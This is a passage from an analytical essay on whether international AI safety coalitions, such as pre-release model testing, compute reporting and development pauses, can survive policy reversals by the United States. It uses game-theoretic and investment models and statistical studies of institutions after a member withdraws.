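# Policy reversals by a leading state and the durability of international AI safety coalitions

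## AI safety coalitions and the leading state

An AI safety coalition is a group of states that coordinate on a shared rule or task to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whether or not a treaty binds them. Its leading state is the member whose resources or control of key assets most affect whether the coalition works. This is the United States, which hosts most of the leading AI developers and designs most AI chips.

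A reversal is a government's abrupt switch between supporting a commitment and dropping or opposing it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British government testers until a US review, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It dropped the request within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The question here is how smaller partners such as Britain decide whether to keep funding their side of such an arrangement without knowing what Washington's policy will be next month.

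### Three kinds of commitment and what they cost

A costly commitment is a promise that a state can keep only by giving up money, trade, security or technological position. Part of this cost is sunk, meaning the state bears it once and cannot recover it. The rest is a running cost, which recurs for as long as the state keeps the promise. If the leading state reverses its policy, a partner that then abandons its own commitment saves only the running cost.

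Pre-release testing means examining a frontier model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before the public can use it. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of current general capability. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up after the first AI safety summit in 2023, does this work. The government pays for staff, computers and secure premises. The developer gives up some engineers' time and accepts a small risk that an unreleased model leaks. Much of the public cost is sunk, since the hard part is recruiting specialists and building the tests. Salaries are a recurring expense, but testing does not reduce a country's exports and hardly weakens its technological position.

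Without American cooperation, such an institute loses early access to American models but keeps nearly everything else. It can still test a model once the model is on sale, though it will see less. In 2025, the most common way to release a notable model was through an interface that lets customers send queries without inspecting the model itself. This accounted for 45 of 95 notable models, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. A partner's institute can examine open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, for as long as it likes without permission.

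Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model, often measured in operations. Compute reporting is a duty to tell a government about large training runs or computing sites. Companies bear most of the burden, since they must do the paperwork and risk rivals learning their plans, while the state needs an office that can understand the reports. These burdens are ongoing but small, unless firms respond by building in countries with weaker reporting requirements.

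A partner acting alone can impose the reporting duty only on sites in its own territory. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. All other countries have had the remaining 18% or so, and American cloud companies own some of that. American developers have not volunteered their compute figures either, which kept Stanford HAI from fully comparing American and Chinese training runs in recent years. Outsiders can estimate a training run's compute from the hardware, the model's design or, failing those, the model's test scores. Without American cooperation, a partner would have to rely on such estimates instead of the declarations a reporting duty would provide.

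A pause agreement commits its members to stop or slow AI development beyond a stated limit. It is by far the most burdensome of the three commitments, and almost all of the burden is ongoing. Developers and their investors forgo products and revenue. Their governments give up technological position and, if they think AI matters for defence, some security. The burden grows with every month that a rival outside the agreement continues development.

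Most partners develop few notable AI models, so they have little to pause. Stanford HAI counted five from South Korea in 2025 and one each from Britain, France and Canada, against 50 from the United States. If those four countries had paused without the United States, they would have suffered some losses and barely slowed frontier development. Taiwan is the exception, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Taiwan's government could in principle slow AI development everywhere, but doing so would harm its own economy far more than any testing programme would.

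### Five forms of reversal

Leading states rarely reverse policy all at once. In *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment, Romero and Patrick (2026) found that the second Trump administration's record with international bodies was mixed and varied by institution. Their cases illustrate most of the forms a reversal can take.

Formal exit is the most visible kind of policy reversal, and it comes with a legal notice and a date. The United States completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) on 22 January 2026. Two weeks earlier, a presidential memorandum had ordered withdrawal from 66 other bodies. Many were small, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, but the list also included the UN's climate convention. The United States stayed in the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the UN itself.

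A leading state can also reverse policy more quietly, by signing a treaty and never completing the domestic steps to ratify it, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. This is a standing risk with the United States because its Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to consent to a treaty. Many treaties also bind no one until they receive a set number or kind of ratifications, called the entry-into-force threshold. If the threshold cannot be reached without the leading state, its partners may prepare for years for a treaty that never takes effect.

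Under non-enforcement, the leading state remains a member but does not do what it promised. Romero and Patrick report that the United States owed the UN about $4 billion in dues by spring 2026, and that in 2025 it sent nobody to the annual UN climate conference or to the G20 summit in Johannesburg. Partners can find it hard to tell when non-enforcement began, because no one gives notice. The request about British testers is closest to this form of reversal, because no agreement ended and Washington only asked two companies to wait.

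A leading state can also pressure others to leave. In October 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and higher port fees against countries that supported a climate deal for shipping, then before the International Maritime Organization. Secondary sanctions, penalties that one state threatens against foreign firms for dealing with a third country, are another form of pressure. When the leading state exits or stops enforcing, a partner benefits less from its commitment, whereas a threat makes the commitment more harmful to keep. A partner may then abandon a commitment that it would have kept without the leading state.

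Rejoining an agreement is also a policy reversal, though partners usually welcome it. The first Trump administration moved to leave the Paris climate agreement and the WHO. President Biden took the United States back into both, and Trump began to withdraw from them again on the first day of his second term. Partners who had adjusted their budgets when the United States left, and again when it returned, had to adjust them a third time.

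That history is an example of policy volatility, meaning repeated reversals or a high chance of one. Scholars who write about hegemonic withdrawal, in which a dominant state ends its support for an international institution, usually have a single lasting exit in mind. (Hegemonic stability theory, an older idea, holds that international rules depend on such a state's support.) After a lasting exit, a partner can decide once whether the agreement is still worthwhile without the United States. Under volatility, the partner must also predict whether the United States will return, and the same prediction can favor keeping one commitment but ending another. A government that closes its testing institute in a bad year must pay to set it up again if Washington comes back, so it has a reason to keep the institute open. But if a government keeps up a pause in the hope of an American return, its losses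 grow each month that the United States stays out.

### Surviving, staying and paying

People who say that an agreement "survived" an American withdrawal may mean that the institution still exists, that the other members have stayed, or that those members still accept the burdens of what they promised. An agreement often meets some of these conditions but not others.

The WHO still exists, but it has lost its largest donor and plans to cut about a quarter of its workforce and merge ten divisions into four, according to Romero and Patrick. China, whose voluntary contribution had been $2.5 million a year, has pledged an extra $500 million over five years. Almost none of these changes would show in a count of member states. Such a count would also miss the UN's unpaid dues, because the member that owes most of the money has never left.

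An AI safety coalition could survive in form while its members do less. A network of testing institutes might keep its name, annual meeting and full membership while each government quietly cut the number of people doing tests. A register of large computing sites might stay open but receive no reports. A state could also leave the network and keep testing at home, which would hurt the network but might make little difference to safety. Scholars call an institution resilient if it keeps its members, their commitment and its activity after a withdrawal. Commitment, meaning whether partners keep funding the work, matters most here. It is also the hardest to observe, because members' effort, unlike the membership list, is often not public.

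### Why the United States is the leading state

The American position in AI rests on developers, chips and cloud computing. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from American organisations in 2025 and 30 from Chinese ones. "Notable" is looser than "frontier", since a model can qualify through historical significance or frequent citation, so the count understates how concentrated frontier development is. Gul (2026) counts three American frontier developers in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. This concentration is part of Washington's power over its partners, because changing policy on frontier models may take only a few conversations.

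The lead is wider in chips. Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. The United States does not make most of these chips, as TSMC's role shows, but its export controls help determine who may buy them. Smugglers have evaded these controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there.

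Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, as Epoch AI calculated from records of chip purchases. That share includes compute they own in any country, and it is only by coincidence close to the 72% that has gone to sites in the United States. When an American company runs a data centre in a partner country, both governments have some claim on it.

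The American share is still growing, and reached 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. China has 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, according to the same report, because Chinese buyers depend more on weaker chips. Three of the roughly sixty largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026 were Chinese, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

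These shares could change faster than they appear to. Stanford HAI reports that world AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of the capacity in place at the end of each year was added during that year. The American lead therefore depends much more on who is buying chips now than on old stockpiles, and a lasting change in export policy would show in the totals within a year or two.

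### Where China's position changes the analysis

China is well behind the United States in compute but probably only some months behind in model quality. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Brookings also describes a lag of several months or more. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which "all but erased" the American lead according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), but the evidence for that was a set of tests in front-end coding, the building of the visible parts of websites. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest leading models in hacking skills, which matter more to a safety agreement (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi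 K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

The effect of a gap that size depends on the commitment. It matters least for testing, and in one respect it helps America's partners, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models and any competent institute can examine them. Compute reporting would leave out about a tenth of the world's compute without China and nearly three-quarters without the United States.

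An agreement to pause without China, however, could not last long even if Washington were fully committed, because eight months of American restraint would let the best Chinese developers catch up if they kept up their pace. China would in effect be a second leading state, and partners would have to worry about reversals by two governments. It would also be harder to bring under a limit than the United States, since Gul counts dozens of strong Chinese developers and only three American ones. A joint limit is still conceivable. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that both governments voiced concern about AI's risks in 2026.

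China's position is partly a result of American policy. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers will be competitive near the frontier by 2028 if the United States loosens its restrictions on compute or fails to tighten them. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with those developers, but the compute figures make the mechanism plausible. China also gives partners an alternative source of AI models. Its open models are cheap and are spreading quickly around the world, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. A partner that already relies on them has less to fear from an American threat to withhold technology. But China could not offer that partner a look at the most capable American models before anyone else had them, which Britain stood to lose in September 2026.

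## What formal models predict when the leader may change its mind

### Whether a coalition needs a leader

A public good, such as clean air, is one that people can enjoy without paying for it and that one person's use does not diminish. Since everyone can wait for someone else to pay, groups tend to produce too little of it. In 1973 the economist Charles Kindleberger applied this reasoning to the world economy. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen, 2008) recounts that he blamed the depth and length of the Great Depression on the lack of a country willing and able to bear the expense of keeping its market open to imports, lending abroad during slumps and providing emergency funds in a crisis. Britain had played this role in the late nineteenth century but was no longer able to between the wars. The United States was not yet willing to then, but took on the role after 1945.

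Hegemonic stability theory, which grew out of this account, holds that international rules are strong while one dominant state bears an outsized share of their cost, and weaken when it stops. The political scientist Robert Gilpin agreed that a dominant state was necessary, but thought it made rules that served its own interests and might threaten others to make them share the cost. This difference matters most to partners after a reversal, because Kindleberger's leader only stops paying, while Gilpin's may use its power against those who carry on. Read strictly, either version implies that an AI safety coalition would decay once Washington left, however much its partners had already spent.

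The historical record does not support such a strict reading of the theory. Stephen Krasner, another early proponent, could explain only three of the six periods of trade history he examined between 1820 and the 1970s. Barry Eichengreen compared the gold standard, the interwar years and the postwar Bretton Woods system of exchange rates, and found evidence both for and against the theory. Cohen points out that much of the debate also rested on a mistake, because American power had declined far less than scholars in the 1970s and 1980s believed. Those scholars mostly asked what happens when a leader weakens. Partners in an AI coalition face a leader that is still strong but may change its mind, so the closest precedent in Kindleberger's history is the United States between the wars.

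In the best-known reply to the theory, *After Hegemony*, Robert Keohane (1984) argues that international institutions are easier to maintain than to create. Setting one up takes long negotiation among governments that do not know whether to trust each other. Once it exists, officials meet regularly, see each other's documents and learn who keeps promises, so each further agreement takes less effort than the last. Keohane borrows a model in which cooperation among firms can settle at either a high or a low level. Conditions must improve a great deal before the firms reach the high level, but they then stay there unless conditions worsen a great deal. Cooperation can therefore outlast the conditions that produced it, including a dominant state's support.

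Keohane also gives reasons why a government might keep a promise that has become a burden. Partners who see it break one agreement may trust it less in others, or retaliate on an unrelated issue. These incentives only partly protect an AI coalition. A government that stops testing models may lose some credibility with the other members. But if Washington wants the testing to stop, continuing could harm the government's trade and defence ties with the United States, which probably matter more to it than that credibility.

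A second criticism is that the leader need not be a single state. Several states can supply a public good together if the group is small enough for each member to notice and respond when another fails to contribute. In 1985, Duncan Snidal therefore called hegemonic stability theory "a special case" of collective action. Such a group works only if its members gain more from their joint effort than they put in. Several national institutes could plausibly meet this condition by dividing up the testing of models already on sale, but a group with only about 18% of the world's AI compute could hardly meet it by pausing AI development.

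In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) found that participation generally rises as a leader's strength declines. In their model, the leader asks every member for the same level of effort, and if a member shirks, everyone stops contributing for a while. Small states drop out first as the leader asks for more, because their contributions add little. A very large leader does best with a few members that each contribute a lot, while a smaller leader accepts less effort from more members.

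The leader in this model becomes weaker but keeps contributing, so the model does not show that an American exit would enlarge an AI coalition. If the leader departs from the agreed rules, the members stop contributing permanently. Stone and colleagues assumed this response, which is one of many possible ways to play the game, so it is not evidence that coalitions collapse after a reversal.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

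The effect of a leader's exit depends on why its partners were cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices that neither side would change alone. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

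A partner in a one-off prisoner's dilemma has no incentive of its own to cooperate. If it was cooperating, the leader must have been rewarding or threatening it, and the leader's exit matters only because those inducements end. In an assurance game, the partner was cooperating willingly, but once the leader exits, the partner's best choice is to leave too. A credible return by the leader would make cooperation the partner's best choice again. Even before any exit, a partner that expects the leader to leave has reason to leave first.

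*GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models behave in strategic situations, treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, a type of assurance game, and races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma. By that classification, pre-release testing is closer to an assurance game and a pause is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

Researchers dispute whether a pause is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, on the grounds that racing endangers the racers themselves. The two papers differ on how heavily governments weigh a future loss of control against the more immediate prospect of domination by a rival.

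*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, with outcomes ranging from a safe win to catastrophe. Their choices depend partly on who is ahead. A front-runner may be able to pause from a position of strength, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up. The paper calculates how harmful the bad outcomes must be before self-interest favors a pause. All of these race models describe serious competitors, so they are more useful for predicting what Washington and Beijing would do than for a country that produces one notable AI model a year.

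### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a partner gives up 10 to join a coalition. It receives 16 in return if the leader stays and 6 if the leader leaves, and staying out is worth nothing. If p is the chance that the leader stays, the partner's expected benefit from joining is 16p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 10p. It should join when 6 + 10p ≥ 10, or p ≥ 0.4. A government that thinks a reversal slightly more likely than not should therefore still join.

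These payoffs make an assurance game from the partner's side, because joining leaves it 6 better off if the leader stays and 4 worse off if the leader leaves. They become a prisoner's dilemma if a partner that stays out still gets 8 from the safety work of the leader and others. Joining while the leader stays then brings a net 6, less than the 8 the partner would get for free, so it should stay out whatever p is.

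Suppose, with the original numbers, that the partner joins and the leader then leaves. If 7 of the partner's cost of 10 is sunk, the partner stays, because staying brings a gain of 6 for a remaining cost of 3. It may well regret having joined, since it ends up with a net loss of 4, but leaving would make that loss 7. If the whole 10 is a running cost, it exceeds the gain of 6, so the partner leaves.

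Running costs make a commitment easier to enter. A partner that can see what the leader does before paying anything risks nothing by signing up, so it can join at any p above zero. This may be why governments find it easy to endorse a pause in principle, since they can sign a declaration today and decide later whether to bear the losses.

If the leader imposes a penalty k on any partner that stays after the exit, the partner with 7 sunk compares a gain of 6 with a cost of 3 + k and stays only if k ≤ 3. A penalty just over 3 therefore makes it leave, even though it has already spent 7. The partner with only running costs leaves even without a penalty.

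A partner that expects the penalty will also be less willing to join. If k is more than 3, the partner knows that it would quit after the leader's exit and lose the 7 it had already put in. If the leader stays, the partner puts in the remaining 3 and gets 16, a gain of 13 before subtracting the initial 7. It therefore joins only if 13p ≥ 7, which raises the threshold from 0.4 to about 0.54, so the threat can deter new members even if the leader never carries it out.

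Secondary sanctions, which the United States has used against foreign firms dealing with Iran, are a penalty of this kind. They also have drawbacks for the leader. Wei (2023), in *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions*, modelled a government's decision to impose sanctions and found that it is less likely to do so when a third state might evade them or retaliate on other issues. By the same logic, the United States would probably threaten a smaller k against a partner that can hurt it in return, such as one that makes something American chip companies need.

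### Investment when the future is uncertain

The partner in this example faces much the same problem as a firm deciding whether to build a factory. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50 with equal probability and stay there. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the factory is worth $1,100 on average, so building it now brings an expected profit of $300. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is worth $386 today. Waiting is better because, if the price falls, the firm avoids having built a factory worth less than it cost. The firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than about $642.

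The same reasoning makes the coalition partner more cautious. With p at 0.5, its expected gain from joining now is 1. If it can wait until the leader's policy is clear and lose nothing in the meantime, it will join half the time and gain 6 when it does, for an average of 3. It should therefore wait, even though p is above the threshold of 0.4. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found in simulations that a firm may do best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Pindyck concludes that stability and credibility may do more for investment than tax incentives. Similarly, a leader that wants its partners to build testing institutes might achieve more with a stable, credible policy than with subsidies.

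Waiting is worthwhile only if delay does little harm and the uncertainty later resolves. Pindyck notes that irreversibility matters less when a firm loses more by delaying, for example if a competitor is about to enter the market. A government that puts off building an institute may miss several generations of models, and specialists may take jobs elsewhere. In Pindyck's example, the price settles permanently after a year. American policy may not settle, and if next year's policy is a poor guide to the year after, a partner gains less by waiting to see it.

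Once the money is spent, uncertainty encourages firms to keep operating. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that firms often put up with operating losses for long periods before they close. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that an effect persists after its cause has gone. A firm that closed would have to pay its entry costs again to return if conditions improved, so firms accept some losses to stay open.

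In the worked example, even a small chance that the leader will return can justify keeping the partner's institute open. Suppose the gain after the leader exits is 2 a year instead of 6, while the running cost remains 3. The partner loses 1 by keeping the institute open for another year, but if it closes the institute and the leader returns the next year, it must spend 7 to reopen. Without discounting, the partner does better to stay open if the chance of a return is more than 1 in 7. A pause has no equivalent reopening cost, because a country can usually resume a pause without rebuilding anything.

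Volatility does not always protect old commitments. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a 1989 working paper, found that the effect of volatility depends on the process that generates it, and that well-established firms are more likely to exit when shocks are more persistent. An American departure that looks permanent should therefore lead more institutes to close than one that the next election might undo, even if both do the same damage this year.

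Research may also be an exception. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, modelled projects with unpredictable results and found that a firm may abandon them quickly as prospects decline, sometimes while their expected profit is still positive. A testing institute is partly a research laboratory, so after an American exit a government might keep the institute's routine work but cut back its more speculative research early.

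### Bargaining, enforcement and the shadow of the future

So far the partner has taken the coalition's terms as given, but in practice governments first have to agree on them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation has a bargaining phase, in which states choose among several acceptable deals, and an enforcement phase, in which they have to keep the deal even though each could gain in the short run by cheating. He therefore argues that it is often a mistake to ask which simple game fits an issue.

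Fearon models enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each state cooperates as long as the other does, and if either detects cheating, cooperation ends permanently. Suppose that a state receives z a year from the deal, could get a by cheating until the other side notices, and loses c a year if there is no cooperation. It discounts future income at a rate r, and cheating takes time Δ to detect. The state keeps the deal if

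rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)].

Both states must meet this condition, which is easier if they care more about the future (a lower r), detect cheating faster (a smaller Δ), gain less by cheating, or lose more without cooperation. Political scientists call the weight that states give to future dealings the "shadow of the future."

A likely reversal shortens that shadow. If there is a constant yearly risk h that the leader will abandon the deal for good, whatever its partners do, this has the same effect in Fearon's formula as raising r to r + h. In one of Fearon's numerical examples, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, the winner of the bargaining gets 1 a year, the loser gets 0, and r is 10%. If we also assume that cheating brings 3 a year and that there is no risk of reversal, the loser would keep the deal even if cheating took almost ten years to detect. If the leader reverses once every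 two years on average, so that h is 0.5, the loser would keep the deal only if detection took no more than about 20 months.

Secret training runs are much harder to detect than a testing institute's failure to publish results, so policy volatility should do more harm to a training pause than to joint testing. An American reversal does not necessarily shorten the time the other partners expect to keep cooperating. If they benefit from each other's work without the United States, they can keep enforcing the deal among themselves.

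Volatility has the opposite effect on bargaining. Fearon treats this phase as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will accept the worse deal. The longer a deal will last, the more the better version is worth and the longer both sides are willing to wait for it. The average delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x and y are what one state would get under its preferred deal and the other deal, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly losses without one. With Fearon's numbers this comes to one year. Replacing r with r + h, again with h at 0.5, reduces it to two months. Partners may therefore settle quickly with a sympathetic American government and obtain a deal that will not last.

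If no deal looks enforceable, governments have little reason to bargain seriously. Fearon expects them to discuss how to improve monitoring, sign vague agreements for political purposes, or not negotiate. A rise in AI declarations could therefore suggest that governments doubt they can enforce anything more specific.

### Predictions that evidence could refute

The models make different predictions about what happens after a leader leaves. If strict hegemonic stability theory is right, other members should participate and spend less within a few years, with larger declines where the leader contributed more. If Keohane is right, established institutions should lose few members, but governments should find it hard to create new ones without the leader. It would count strongly against the strict theory if many institutions had kept paying for their work, rather than merely continuing to exist,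 after losing their dominant member.

The investment models predict that partners will keep commitments longer when the costs are mostly sunk than when running costs are high. They also predict that partners will start fewer sunk-cost projects when the leader's policy is volatile, and close more existing ones when its departure looks permanent. Evidence that governments closed testing institutes as readily as they abandoned export restrictions after similar reversals would count against these models. The worked example implies that a threat would drive out partners that would stay after an exit alone, so researchers need to record threats and exits separately.

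Fearon's model is harder to test, because governments may never begin serious talks on agreements they expect to fail. Existing treaties are therefore a biased sample, and a high survival rate among them is weak evidence about a pause that nobody has been able to negotiate. Fearon suggests studying a whole issue over time, including the years without talks. For AI, this would mean counting the proposals governments dropped as well as those they signed.

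In the standard theory of environmental treaties, which *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reviews, an agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider by joining. Such models often treat countries as interchangeable, so that only the number of members matters. That assumption fits AI poorly, because losing the United States would matter more than losing ten typical partners.

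The models often leave out cheating as well. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) acknowledges that its model accounts for members that leave but not for members that stay and fail to comply.

The worked example also holds payoffs fixed, but real payoffs change with events. In *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), the stability of a climate coalition depends on how far warming has gone. Similarly, an AI accident could make testing valuable enough to keep a partner in the coalition after an American exit, and a rapid advance by a rival could make a pause intolerable.

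Domestic politics is the largest omission. The example treats the partner as a single decision-maker comparing costs and benefits, but a real government includes a finance ministry that wants savings, a security service that wants access to American models, and ministers who may not be in office next year. Keohane concedes that no serious study of decision-making finds governments to be purely rational. A minister might keep an institute open because closing it would be embarrassing, and this would look the same in the data as a sensible decision based on sunk costs.

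The models also treat p as known. Partners have to estimate it from speeches, elections and past reversals, and two governments may reach very different estimates from the same events. One may see a White House request to delay testing as a misunderstanding, and another may see it as the first step towards an exit. The two governments would then behave differently even if their costs and benefits were identical.

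## Statistical studies of agreements after a member leaves

The United States has withdrawn from enough institutions since 1945 for researchers to test strict hegemonic stability theory against Keohane's more hopeful view. The results fall between the two and depend heavily on how strictly researchers define an institution's survival.

### The first ExitUS count

The political scientist Tim Heinkelmann-Wild compiled ExitUS, a database of cases in which the United States ended its support for an international institution. *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild 2021) examines 115 of these cases from 1945 to 2020, 50 involving organisations and 65 involving agreements. Besides formal exits, the database includes cases in which the United States signed an agreement without ratifying it or cut off all its funding to an organisation. A membership list would miss these reversals. But when the United States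 never ratified an agreement, its partners lost only a prospective member, which is probably easier to cope with than losing a member they relied on.

For each case, Heinkelmann-Wild compared the ten years before the withdrawal with the ten years after it, using three measures. Participation meant the number of members or ratifications, and activity meant regular meetings. Commitment meant that members of an organisation filled the gap in its budget, or that parties to an agreement did not publicly question its validity. An institution was resilient if all three measures held steady or rose, and in decay if any of them fell.

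By this standard, 75 institutions (65%) were resilient, with a higher rate among organisations (40 of 50, or 80%) than agreements (36 of 65, or 55%). These subtotals add up to 76, as do the paper's separate figures for the Cold War and the years since, so the 75 is probably an error. Investment models predict a gap in this direction, because members have already paid for an organisation's staff, offices and procedures. The test for organisations was also harder, because replacing American money takes more effort than staying quiet.

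Heinkelmann-Wild then used a regression to estimate how much several factors changed the probability of resilience. A one-unit rise on an index of institutional strength, which covers precise rules, a large secretariat and powers to monitor and enforce, added about 38 percentage points. A link to human rights added 28, and each additional powerful member added 2.5. The probability was 29 points lower if the United States was relevant to the institution's task. Whether the exit was formal and how long it lasted made no significant difference.

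The figure for American relevance matters most for AI, but it is hard to interpret. Heinkelmann-Wild judged relevance from press coverage, think-tank reports and earlier scholarship, mostly written by people who could already see how the institutions were faring. The United States counted as relevant to an institution if cooperation no longer seemed worthwhile without it, or if Washington was undermining the institution from outside. The variable therefore combines a leader's absence with its hostility, which had different effects in the worked example above. A testing coalition that needs early access to American models would probably meet the first condition even if Washington did nothing to undermine it.

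The estimates are also fragile. The fullest model has ten variables and only 40 cases of decay, while a common rule of thumb is to have about ten cases per variable. The index of institutional strength had a significant effect, but three narrower measures that Heinkelmann-Wild tried in its place did not. The lack of a comparison group of institutions that the United States did not leave is a larger problem, because some of the 40 might have decayed even if it had stayed.

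### The count after a change of method

In 2025 Heinkelmann-Wild published a longer version of the database in a German article, *Die Abkehr von Hegemonialmächten aus „ihren“ Ordnungen*. It lists 166 withdrawals up to 2024 and traces what happened to 130 institutions. Of these, 46 (35%) were resilient, 67 (52%) declined and 17 (13%) failed, which almost exactly reverses the proportions in the earlier version.

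| | 2021 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Cases traced | 115 | 130 |
| Organisations and agreements | 50 and 65 | 29 and 101 |
| Period compared | Ten years before and ten after | One year before and up to ten after |
| Commitment to an organisation | Others fill the budget gap | Share of mandatory dues that members pay |
| Commitment to an agreement | No public rejection of its rules | Share of ratifications within four years of signing |
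| Resilient | 65% | 35% |
| Declined or failed | 35% | 65% |

The later version has a higher proportion of agreements, which are less often resilient, but this explains little of the change. At the 2021 survival rates for organisations and agreements, about 61% of the 130 institutions would have been resilient. Most of the remaining drop must come from the new coding or the new cases. For agreements, the later version measures whether governments ratified instead of what they said, which is closer to a commitment that demands something of them. This measure may understate resilience, because ratifications could slow once the keenest states have joined, whatever the United States does.

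A third publication, *(De-)Coding "America First"* (2025), covers 41 challenges to 24 institutions in President Trump's first term and describes those institutions as "largely resilient". The same scholar's work can therefore support an optimistic or a pessimistic conclusion. The 35% figure seems the better guide to whether partners keep contributing, because it relies more on their actions.

The UN Population Fund and UNRWA, the agency for Palestinian refugees, both lost American money under Trump, but other members responded differently. The Population Fund had a good reputation and support from civil society groups, and its secretariat persuaded other members to give more. UNRWA was already controversial and had a reputation for poor management. Its secretariat also asked for more money, but some members followed the United States and cut their contributions. Heinkelmann-Wild concludes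 that institutions last when another government or the secretariat is both willing and able to lead. This is plausible, but researchers can most easily tell who was able to lead once they know whether the institution survived.

### Which organisations die

*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. An organisation can decay for decades without closing, and the study counted one as dead if it fell below three members, held no plenary meeting for ten years or dissolved its secretariat. By this broad definition, 136 of the 532, about a quarter, died. The study used survival models, which estimate how a factor changes the risk of death in a given year.

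Withdrawal by an average member had no statistically significant effect on that risk. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas take this as support for their view that most organisations can do without any one member. But the estimate is very imprecise, which makes the result less reassuring. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a risk about 60% lower to one about six times higher. Withdrawals occurred in only 1.4% of the yearly observations, so even a large sample of organisations contains little information about their effects.

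When a founding member withdrew, an agreement's risk of collapse was about five times as high, with an interval from 1.4 to 20. The cases suggest that founders often left because of wider problems that also threatened the agreement. For example, founders left the Warsaw Pact as the Cold War ended, and the same upheaval would have ended the alliance even if they had stayed.

Exit by an economically powerful member had the opposite association. In the model, the risk of death fell almost to zero after such an exit, which is too extreme to take literally. The main model covers only the year right after an exit, and almost certainly no organisation in the sample died in the year after losing an economic power. Over a longer period, five of the 51 organisations that lost one did die. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that this proportion is low because the organisations often reformed or the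 powerful state came back. They also found that withdrawals followed by a return were associated with longer survival, but part of that result is automatic, since a state can only rejoin an organisation that still exists.

The United States is often both a founder and an economic power, so the two findings point in opposite directions when it leaves. The study reports that the United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, none of which died. But it also describes the International Tin Council. The United States dropped out in 1982 by not signing a new treaty, and the council closed in 1990 after tin prices collapsed.

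The closest parallel to AI may be the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that produced aluminium ore. Australia, which mined 30% of the world's bauxite, announced its departure in 1991. The association lost money and market power, and its members dissolved it within a few years. The United States hosts a much larger share of the world's AI compute than Australia had of bauxite production. A group that tried to limit compute without the United States would have the same difficulty, but a group that shared testing methods would not.

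None of these results applies directly to a loose network of testing institutes. Political scientists usually count a body as an international organisation only if it has at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat, according to Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*. Networks without a treaty or secretariat are probably easier for members to neglect, but they also need less money to keep going.

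### Whether others follow, and whether the leaver returns

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, who found little effect on survival, seem to contradict themselves on contagion, in which one state's exit prompts others. Their 2024 study lists contagion among the main causes of withdrawal, citing their own 2019 work. But their 2026 policy brief, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, says that contagion is not the norm and that most exits are one-offs.

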